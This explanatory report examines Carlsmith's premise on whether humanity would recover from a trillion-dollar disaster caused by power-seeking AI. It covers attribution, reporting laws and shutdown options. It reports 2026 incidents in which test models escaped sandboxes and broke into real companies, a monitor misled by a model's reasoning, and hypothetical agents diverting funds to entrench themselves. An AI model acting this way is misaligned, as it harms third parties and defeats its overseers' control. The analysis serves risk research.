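# Whether a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI would lead to correction

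## The correction premise and the disaster it assumes

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems, pursuing objectives nobody meant them to have, gain so much control over the world that humans permanently lose theirs. The case for worrying about it starts from the observation that money, computers, influence and continuing to exist help with almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans and understands how useful these things are may pursue them even if its designers never wanted it to. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites papers by Stephen Omohundro from 2008 and Nick Bostrom from 2012 for the idea, and argues that its leading defenses fall well short of justifying the worry.

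The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the leading versions of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He splits the worry into six steps, all of them to happen by 2070, and gives each a rough probability. In the fifth, he supposes that misaligned AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, and estimates how likely it is that people fail to recover and the problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost control of the future. This report calls the fifth step the "correction premise" and the disaster it assumes the "damage condition".

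### The six steps and their probabilities

The table puts Carlsmith's premises into plain words. The last column multiplies the probabilities together as the argument goes along.

| Step | What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the steps before it | All steps so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
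| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
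| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically cuts the value of the futures open to human civilization | 95% | 5.1% |

Every number after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. The 40% in the fifth row is Carlsmith's estimate of how likely the fifth step is if the first four all come true, not of the overall chance that AI disempowers humanity. To judge it, a reader has to picture a world in which the disaster has happened, along with whatever made it possible, and that changes what else to expect of that world.

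Carlsmith gave about a 13.5% chance to a future that contains the trillion-dollar disaster, and 5.4% to one in which disempowerment follows. The remaining 8% or so covers futures in which the disaster happens and humanity keeps control. So although Carlsmith wrote the report to explain a serious worry, he thought in 2021 that a world hit this hard was somewhat more likely to recover than not. An appendix restates the premises in optimistic form to check the effect of gloomy wording. In that version, the fifth premise is a 60% chance that the power-seeking will not scale.

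Carlsmith acknowledges that the numbers are imprecise. Trying low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were in mind. The 40% for the correction premise is a judgment from April 2021. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual premises. If only the correction premise had changed, it would have had to rise to about 78% to bring the total to 10%. More likely, several of the estimates changed.

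Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for a chapter, "Existential risk from power-seeking AI," in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an academic collection on the ethics of the far future. The correction premise stayed the same in substance. Thorstad, who takes the six premises directly from the chapter, gives the fifth as the claim that the problem "will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity," and the abstract of the 2021 report has the same words. Thorstad's list drops the conditional form and adds labels to the premises, and its fourth premise covers power-seeking "in high-impact ways" without giving a dollar figure. The trillion dollars and the 40% both come from the 2021 report.

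### Which systems, and which failures, count

Carlsmith's argument covers only AI systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. A system can qualify by excelling at a few of these, even if it is mediocre at everything else. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans. Carlsmith calls a system with all three an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

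The third property, strategic awareness, is the most demanding. A system that has it could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that knowledge when it planned. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, makes plans in Carlsmith's sense but lacks this awareness because it models only the game.

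Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as behavior that the designers did not intend and that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that misjudges a stock and loses money is not misaligned, because its objective was right and it only performed badly. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a poor presentation.

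Misaligned power-seeking is narrower still. Suppose an AI system runs the electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms, which may kill people. This behavior is misaligned, but the system has not tried to gain or keep control of anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to plan its electricity deliveries better, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it from the grid.

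Damage counts toward the trillion dollars only if AI power-seeking caused it. A grid collapse caused by an ordinary software fault doesn't count, however much it costs. Nor does a fraud ring that uses an obedient AI system to empty bank accounts, because Carlsmith leaves out scenarios in which AI gives too much power to the wrong humans. Real incidents will be harder to classify. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous account of when to blame a system's objectives rather than something else, and doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. Two careful people could therefore examine the same disaster and disagree about whether it meets the damage condition.

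### Correcting a system and correcting what produced it

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. Correction can be easy, as when a lab sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but it may be very hard if a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

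Both examples concern a single system, whereas Carlsmith's correction premise is about power-seeking that scales "in aggregate." A company could shut down the model that did the damage, delete every copy, and then train the next model by the same method under the same commercial pressure. That would correct one system without changing the conditions that produced it. Carlsmith names three basic factors behind the problem: the difficulty of building capable systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, the strong incentives to use such systems anyway, and the large number of companies and governments in a position to take the risk. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response will probably have to change at least one of these.

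Even if people corrected every system involved in a trillion-dollar disaster, the correction premise could still come true through systems built after the disaster.

People might also fail to correct a system and still not lose everything. Carlsmith briefly considers a future in which an AI system has made so many backup copies that removing them all would require shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer, or in which it controls weapons that would make further conflict ruinous. Humans might then compromise with it or confine it to a limited domain, and end up sharing power. Carlsmith calls that situation "quite dire" and doubts it would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to take more power. But it would not yet be disempowerment, which has to be permanent and affect nearly all humans.

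Humans could be disempowered without a single AI ruling the world. Many competing systems would be enough, if humans no longer had a say. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no one person or institution rules the world.

### Why 40 percent

Carlsmith explains this number in only three sentences, though much of the argument depends on it. A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the complete disempowerment of humanity, and power-seeking that causes such damage will not inevitably lead to disempowerment. Yet if the damage has reached this level and all the earlier premises are also true, "things are looking dire." The world might still correct the problem at that point, but Carlsmith thinks this is far from certain.

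Carlsmith adds that the first consideration carries more weight if take-off is slow. Take-off is the transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and more dangerous one. If it takes many years, people gain experience with failures while AI systems are still fairly weak, and have time to put remedies in place. If it takes months, perhaps because AI systems are doing most of the work of improving AI, remedies may not be ready when they are needed. A six-month lead over rivals also matters much more when progress is fast, and the party in the lead may be a misaligned AI system.

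Carlsmith discusses both sides at greater length earlier in the report. A system that seeks power on a large scale may not get it. It has to obtain computers, money or factories in a world with its own defenses, many of them probably run by other AI systems, and outperforming the best individual humans does not mean outperforming the best human organizations with the best available technology. Serious incidents can also lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, as nuclear accidents did to some extent for nuclear power.

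One reason for pessimism is that if a disaster this large happens, smaller failures will presumably have come first without prompting a good enough response. Safe systems may also cost more or perform worse than risky ones, which would put anyone using them to contain the damage at a disadvantage. Finally, the disaster could bring out power-seeking in systems that took no part in it. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system may behave well for a long time after deployment because open power-seeking is not yet worth the risk of getting caught. That calculation can change if other misaligned systems disrupt society badly enough.

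These considerations rule out extreme answers, but they don't justify choosing 40% over 25% or 60%, and Carlsmith doesn't claim they do.

Thorstad would put the number lower, or at least thinks the usual arguments leave a gap here, because power-seeking comes in degrees. Nearly everyone wants money, far fewer people would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone wants permanent control of humanity. So evidence that many AI systems would seek power does not establish that they would seek it to the point of disempowering humanity. If we assume the damage condition, we grant Carlsmith a good part of what Thorstad disputes, since some systems would already have done enormous harm to others in seeking power. But those systems might still not try to disempower humanity, since one that stole a few billion dollars to get more computing time for its task may have no reason to govern anyone.

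Carlsmith's phrase "in aggregate" offers a partial reply. Even if no single system seeks unlimited power, thousands that each seek a modest amount could together leave humans with less and less. But this reply requires that the modest amounts add up and that people let this happen. The correction premise leaves open whether people would.

### How much a trillion dollars is

Carlsmith gives the figure in 2021 dollars. American consumer prices have risen by roughly a fifth since then, so it comes to about $1.2 trillion in today's money, or around 1% of the world's annual output.

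The report compares the trillion-dollar threshold with past disasters, also in 2021 dollars. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, a little under a sixth of the threshold. The Chernobyl nuclear accident cost about $770 billion, or about three quarters of it. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, sixteen times the threshold.

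Roughly half of the Covid-19 figure is the value that the two economists placed on deaths and lasting ill health, so the comparison only works if human lives count as damage. Carlsmith doesn't define "damage". If lives do count, a disaster could reach the trillion-dollar threshold without destroying any property. At $10 million per life, which is near the values that US government agencies use when they weigh safety rules, 100,000 deaths come to a trillion dollars.

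The comparisons are much better for judging the size of the loss than the difficulty of recovery. Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost many times more than the damage condition requires, but humanity was never at risk of losing control of its future to the virus. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but, as Carlsmith remarks, it doesn't try to avoid the cleanup, and strategically aware systems might. Damage is also only a rough guide to how much power a system has gained. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain influence mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, and a system that did this well could come to control a great deal while causing almost no damage.

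A fall in share prices is not damage in this sense. When investors mark down a group of companies by a trillion dollars, they have changed their minds about what future profits are worth, but the factories and power lines are still there. If a real disaster caused the fall, the lower prices largely reflect destroyed property and lost output that a damage estimate already includes, so adding the fall in share prices to that estimate would count the same loss twice.

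Theft is harder to count because stolen money still exists, and an economist adding up society's losses would usually treat ordinary theft as a transfer from one person to another. That makes less sense when the thief is an AI system that nobody controls, because people no longer control the money and the system is using it for its own projects. This is the kind of harm Carlsmith has in mind, so it seems reasonable to count what the victims lost.

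### What the condition leaves open

Carlsmith introduces the sum with the word "say," as an example of what high-impact power-seeking might mean, so it would be a mistake to read the wording too strictly. But it does allow a wider range of disasters than the phrase "trillion-dollar disaster" brings to mind.

The trillion dollars in damage can come from one system or add up across a hundred thousand, built by different companies and with nothing in common except that each had flawed objectives. The damage only has to reach that total by 2070. Taken literally, losses of about $20 billion a year from 2021 onward would meet the condition, even if no disaster occurred at any point in those five decades.

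The damage condition can be met even if investigators wrongly blame foreign hackers, or if no one has added up the losses. It therefore differs from what most people mean by a warning shot, which has to alert people to the danger. Carlsmith uses that term for misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in comparatively weak systems, which gives them evidence of the danger while there is still time to act. Later writers extend the term to large disasters.

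The correction premise also doesn't require a pause between the trillion-dollar damage and the takeover. An AI takeover that succeeded in one continuous push would pass the trillion-dollar mark along the way, so the damage condition would hold and the correction premise would come true, even though people never had a chance to respond. Some researchers think this is the normal case. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, wrote a response to Carlsmith's report. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, he does not expect misaligned systems to do trillions of dollars of damage without also causing an existential catastrophe.

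If Soares is right, the correction premise is close to certain once the damage condition holds, because the two describe the same event. If Soares is wrong, there are many possible futures in which the damage is done, the systems have not taken control, and people still have decisions to make. Carlsmith's 40% averages over both kinds of future. Judging how well governments and companies would respond to a disaster requires a figure for the second kind alone, which Carlsmith doesn't give.

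### Three invented disasters

The following three cases are hypothetical, not forecasts. In each, APS systems that seek power because of flaws in their objectives cause just over $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, so each satisfies the damage condition. Each case pauses at that point, with what happens next still undecided.

In the single attack, one model disables payments and electricity across North America and Europe for days. It does this to keep its operators from cutting off its access to computers, an aim that nobody gave it. The two regions account for roughly half of world output, so if all economic activity in both stopped, the loss would reach a trillion dollars in about a week. A real outage would not stop all activity, but it would also wreck equipment, spoil food and medicine, and kill people, so several days is in the right range. People everywhere would know that something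 terrible had happened and roughly when it began.

The accumulated losses come from 40,000 separate thefts and intrusions over two years, at an average of $25 million each. About 55 happen each day, across banks, hospitals, city governments and manufacturers in dozens of countries. Many AI systems from several developers are responsible. Some take money and spend it on computing capacity, while others break into company networks and stay there. A large bank can absorb a $25 million loss, though the same loss can force a small hospital to close. Hardly any of the incidents would make international news, and each looks a lot like the crimes that human hackers were already committing.

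In the case of the embedded system, some 2,000 large firms have handed their daily operations to AI agents, which order supplies, schedule staff and shipments, negotiate contracts and approve payments. Over time, without any break-in, the agents divert an average of $500 million from each firm to purposes no one there approved, chiefly extra computing capacity and contracts that make the agents harder to replace. For a firm that takes in $25 billion a year, this is 2% of one year's revenue, about as much as a disappointing product or a rise in shipping costs might lose it. The firms keep trading throughout, though most could no longer fill an order without the agents.

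## Whether the damage would be traced to misaligned AI

Correcting the AI systems behind a trillion-dollar loss requires finding out that they caused it, and why. Investigators would first have to notice a loss that calls for a single explanation, then find that AI played a part and identify the model and whoever was running it. Finally, they would have to decide whether the model followed a harmful instruction (misuse), made a mistake while pursuing a proper goal (malfunction) or pursued a goal nobody wanted (misaligned objectives). An inquiry can stall at any of these steps, or reach a wrong answer that leads to the wrong remedy.

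| What investigators must establish | Evidence they need | Who usually holds it | What a wrong answer leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The losses belong together | Outage records, accounts, insurance claims | Victims, auditors, insurers | Each victim repairs its own damage and moves on |
| AI was involved | Server logs showing the speed and number of actions | Victims and the security firms they hire | Police look for a human gang, or one government punishes another |
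| Which model, and who ran it | Account records, prompts, stolen credentials, network addresses | The company that hosts or runs the model | The responsible system keeps running |
| Misuse, malfunction or misaligned objectives | The full record of instructions and reasoning, plus the model itself for replays | The developer | Banning a user or fixing a setting leaves the objectives as they were, while retraining an obedient model leaves the criminal free |

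The best evidence on whether the damage would be traced to misaligned AI comes from much smaller incidents. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' computers during security tests, and the four developers had to work out what had happened.

### Identifying the model and its operator

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company used its own AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed in hours a timeline that would usually take days. But it couldn't identify the model behind the attack or who was running it, and it reported the matter to law enforcement.

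The operator was OpenAI, which didn't yet know its models were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models had escaped from a closed environment while taking a hacking test. On July 17 the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research systems set off an investigation, and on July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. While investigating, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

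OpenAI went public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That is very fast, and it depended on both companies keeping good records and being willing to compare them.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to a hacking test but advised letting the test continue. On July 5 they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, added protections and resumed testing on July 7, but agents got onto the internet again the next day. Staff had seen the activity and knew which test it came from, but the people leading incident response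 had not understood what it meant.

Another episode took longer to surface. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had made to a German programming wiki in May and June. The edits went undetected until late August. OpenAI did not report the episode at first, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*.

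### Deciding whether the model was misaligned

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by July 24 had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest was from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before it published on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

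All three incidents came from exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

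Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, downloaded its user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into the systems of an unrelated business but stopped when it recognized the business as real.

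In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In two of the three incidents, the models involved, Mythos 5 and the research model, wrote in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation. If the two models believed this, their error was like that of Carlsmith's trading program that misjudges a stock, a factual mistake made while pursuing an acceptable objective.

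About six weeks later, Anthropic published a longer assessment that reversed this verdict. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, editing what it had just seen to make its surroundings look more real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at around 45%. If the model had gone ahead because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

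The belief did matter a little. When the researchers added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by that route. But it took very strong evidence to change the model's behavior. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems, while the model in the original run had clearly labeled only about 1% as real. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of doubts that never appeared in its written reasoning, though it considers that evidence weak.

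Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had acted recklessly, persisting with a task even when it could do harm. It also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The other models needed separate diagnoses. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. It took some action against the company in 69% of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A model like this may need quite a different fix from Mythos 5.

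The July search missed a fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the means to find it in its records. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, although Anthropic's count excludes a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute.

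It is arguable whether any of this was misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. They did gain access that nobody meant them to have, much like the grid system in Carlsmith's example that hacks other computers to plan its deliveries better, though these models had instructions to hack something. After a trillion-dollar disaster, the same argument would arise, and the company making it would have far more at stake.

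A model's reasoning could mislead an inquiry that uses AI to read the logs. In one of Anthropic's checks, an automated monitor given both Mythos 5's actions and its reasoning flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Investigators would still need a model's reasoning to judge its objectives.

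### What Meta and Google disclosed

Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular but released much less of the evidence. In a statement carried by Shepparton News in August, Meta said that a configuration error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta said it was still investigating, and it declined to say more about what the model had done, according to a WUWM radio report (2026).

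Outsiders have so little information that they can't even agree on whether there was damage. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents, and the Meta case appears to be in it twice. According to OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. But OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the other company's internal systems and classes them as harm to property. AI wrote both summaries. Anyone adding up losses from a database like this would count the same event twice, with a different amount each time.

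Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, and had not thought they required public disclosure.

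Gemini reportedly stopped as soon as it recognized that the companies were real. That is somewhat reassuring, but one good outcome is little evidence of what a model usually does. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten further actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The remarks Sabin quotes from Google cover its contact with the victims and changes to the testing process, and include no comparable replays.

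### How quickly investigators name an attacker

Large cyberattacks give some idea of how long attribution usually takes. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures in under four weeks. The US government took about four months to formally attribute the SolarWinds espionage campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It took about seven months to blame North Korea for the WannaCry malware of 2017, and nearly eight to blame Russia's military for NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide the same year. NotPetya did roughly $10 billion of damage, or 1% of Carlsmith's threshold. Governments may know who was responsible well before they announce it, so these delays are upper limits on how long the investigations took.

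These are also the cases that governments tried hardest to solve. Third Way, an American think tank, estimated in 2018 that fewer than 1% of reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. The share of cases solved is higher, because investigators can identify culprits they can't arrest, but most cybercrime gets far less attention than the Sony hack did.

Some disasters never get an agreed cause. Scientists still dispute where the 1918 influenza and Covid-19 began, and a pathogen designed with an AI system's help might carry no trace of it. The best evidence of an AI system's role is often the provider's log, which may be missing or incomplete. Providers don't keep every conversation, an attacker can spread the work over several accounts and models, and no provider has a record when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. A company that has the decisive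 log may prefer not to disclose it, particularly if the damages would bankrupt the company.

Still, providers do catch a good deal of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations, from fraud to biological misuse, that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, though nobody knows how many it missed. Outside investigators have also traced attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google's Mandiant unit traced the theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours to a suspected profit-seeking attacker.

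An attack's speed often reveals that AI was involved, because no human team could type fast enough to carry it out. But now that criminals routinely use AI agents, speed doesn't indicate whether a person or the AI initiated the attack. An investigator who sees another automated theft will reasonably assume that a human thief is behind it, and will usually be right. Misaligned systems would benefit from that assumption as long as they behaved like criminals' tools.

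### The three disasters under investigation

The single attack is the easiest to trace. It would be obvious that payments and electricity had failed across two continents, and every affected company would have logs from the same few days. The operators would also know that they had been about to cut off the model's access to computers, which is a strong clue to the motive. Most of the world's investigators would be on the case, and they would probably identify the model within weeks.

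The outage might destroy or lock away records, and frightened governments would be under pressure to name a culprit within days. If they blamed a rival state, they might retaliate while the model was still running. The last step would also be harder than the others, because the developer could say that a saboteur had instructed the model. Testing that claim would require the full record and the model, as it did at Anthropic.

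Accumulated losses would be hard even to recognize as a single disaster. A trillion dollars over two years is $500 billion a year, about 30 times the $16.6 billion in internet crime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024. Insurers and central banks would surely notice a rise on that scale, but they would probably call it a crime wave and might not agree on its size. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures had forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. That figure covers more countries and far more kinds of cost than the FBI's, but when published estimates differ this much, an additional $500 billion can be hard to pick out.

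Each of the 40,000 victims would see only its own $25 million loss. The bank would call its insurer, and the hospital would call the police, who would record a theft. Suppose investigators traced one case in a hundred to a misaligned model. That would make 400 cases and $10 billion in losses, enough to alarm anyone who saw them together. But the cases would be spread over dozens of countries and several developers, and each developer might treat its few cases as isolated faults. The traced cases would also be a poor sample, since cases are easiest to solve when the model is hosted and its provider cooperates, so investigators could only guess how many of the other 39,600 had the same cause.

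People may never recognize this kind of harm as an event, because it does not happen on a particular day and they adjust to the higher losses by paying larger insurance premiums and hiring more security staff. Remedies for a crime wave, such as better passwords, more police and perhaps more AI for defense, might cut the losses substantially without anyone examining the objectives of the systems responsible.

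With the embedded system, firms might not even file a police report. The agents had authority to approve payments, so the missing $500 million could look like the result of a bad year for purchasing. An auditor at one firm could find a few odd contracts and get a plausible business reason for each from the agent's own records. To see the pattern, someone would have to compare purchasing decisions across many of the 2,000 firms, and competitors don't normally show each other their contracts. The companies that supply the agents are better placed to spot it, if they keep logs for all their customers and have reason to look.

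Once somebody suspects the agents, however, this could be the easiest case to settle. The agents and the records still exist, so researchers could replay a purchasing decision many times, changing only whether a contract makes the agent harder to replace. If the agent kept choosing such contracts even when they cost more, that would be good evidence about its objectives. But the firms would have to want the answer, and they might not, because most could no longer fill an order without the agents.

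### What incident-reporting laws add

Two American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident." New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after a developer determines that one has occurred. Both deadlines depend on when the developer itself knows of the incident. On July 17, OpenAI still thought of itself as only a customer of Hugging Face, the victim, so it would have had nothing to report under either law.

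California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's law also has a $1 billion threshold.

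The single attack would pass that mark within hours. The laws make it an offense for a developer to keep quiet, but the maximum fine is $1 million, per violation in California and for a first violation in New York, which is trivial next to liability for a trillion dollars. California's protection for employees who report dangers may do more to get the facts out.

Neither law would be likely to reveal a total built from small losses. Each of the accumulated losses is $25 million, and each firm's loss to the embedded system is $500 million. Both amounts are below the billion-dollar mark, so nobody would have to report them, and New York's shorter deadline would make no difference. A regulator might agree to treat 2,000 diversions by the same model as one incident, but only after someone had connected them, and the report was supposed to help make that connection.

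The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would set a lower reporting threshold. According to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report $100 million of damage, ten deaths, a loss of control, or a model that hides its actions from monitoring. The $100 million threshold would cover the embedded system's diversions if anyone recognized them as damage, but it is still four times the average accumulated loss. The bill also exempts anything that happens during structured testing, which would have included the summer's break-ins. In a letter about the Meta case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asks for federal disclosure requirements that also cover tests.

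A government could find the accumulated losses only if both victims and developers reported much smaller thefts, with enough technical detail to match the reports. Hugging Face and OpenAI made their match using two credentials, a server name and a storage account. They had only one break-in to compare, and both were already looking for its cause.

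## Why shutting the systems down could fail

Even after investigators identify the AI system that did the damage, Carlsmith says people may be unable to stop it, or unwilling to accept the losses from stopping it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes incidents where regaining control is "impossible" from those where it is "extremely costly," and argues that people have to prepare for the impossible kind in advance by limiting what an AI system could attack.

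A government that can't find the copies of a system needs better ways to search. Better searching won't help if the government knows where every copy is and leaves them running because it would rather keep the service.

### What a shutdown has to reach

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. Shutting it down means stopping every computer that runs a copy.

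Shutting down an AI system is easiest when the only copies are on the developer's own servers. Staff can then stop the model in minutes, and most of the delay comes from deciding whether to do so. For example, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the June alert to a hacking test but let the test continue.

Most business customers use models that run on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which can cut them off worldwide within hours. Some developers, including Mistral and Cohere, also license models that banks and government agencies run on their own machines. The developer can cancel the license, but the customer's staff have to turn the model off. A well-run bank could probably do that in a day. Getting thousands of customers in dozens of countries to do it would take weeks, and some might refuse.

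An open-weight model can't be recalled, because people who have downloaded it keep their copies even if a site such as Hugging Face takes down the file within minutes. Governments could make it a crime to run the model and press cloud companies to look for it on their machines. That might work fairly well for the largest open-weight models, which need hundreds of gigabytes of memory on specialized chips that most users rent. Cloud companies could end much of that use within weeks. But people could keep copying and running a model small enough for a laptop for as long as they wanted.

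If copies of an AI system are running in unknown places, someone has to find them before they can be shut down. Police and security firms have experience of this with malware. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a program that criminals had put on more than a million computers. That April they used the servers to delete it from infected machines, but Emotet was back by November. Police could delete it remotely because they had found a central point of control, which copies of an AI system may not have.

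It is much easier to keep a model from escaping than to find it afterward. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments work to strengthen the security of model weights.

In the single attack, shutdown depends largely on whether the model is still only on its developer's servers. If it is, the operators can cut it off the same day, and restoring electricity and payments will be harder. With the accumulated losses, responders would have to find many systems from several developers, and might never know whether they had found them all. With the embedded system, everyone knows where the agents are.

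### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), a researcher at the American research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do about an AI system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* covers only measures with global reach that one country might take alone and at short notice. It excludes local steps such as cutting power to a data center, though Vermeer expects these to be an important part of any response.

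| Measure | Reach | Harm to everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detonating nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below | Strong pulses over about 100,000 square kilometers per warhead, so about 150 warheads for a tenth of the world's land | Wrecked power grids and communications, and a risk that other nuclear powers take it for an attack and retaliate |
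| Having the largest network companies withdraw their internet routes | Nearly the whole internet, if nearly all of these companies act together; most are probably outside the United States | Disruption of finance, industry, public safety and military functions |
| Shutting down the root servers of the system that turns website names into addresses | Most lookups fail after about a day; nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States | Similar disruption, arriving more gradually |
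| Disconnecting major internet exchanges and undersea cables | Most traffic, if crews disable the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables | Some regions could lose their connection entirely |
| Releasing AI tools that starve the rogue system of computing power or delete it | Potentially any computer the rogue system has reached | The tools could have unintended effects or escape human control |

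Vermeer doubts that any of these methods would work reliably. Ordinary building materials weaken an electromagnetic pulse, and nobody can know how much a pulse would damage modern electronics without setting one off. An internet shutdown would at best contain the system. People would still have to remove it from each computer and organize that work without the internet.

Vermeer finds the AI tools somewhat more promising, though they are speculative. They could run on whole data centers, while the rogue system would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But a tool independent enough to beat a rogue system may also be too independent for people to control.

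A trillion-dollar loss wouldn't by itself justify wrecking power grids or turning off the internet. Leaders would consider these measures only if they expected something much worse to follow. A country acting alone has few options with worldwide reach that are stronger than ordinary police work but less destructive than these. Vermeer proposes that countries plan together before a crisis, so that each can act quickly on its own territory.

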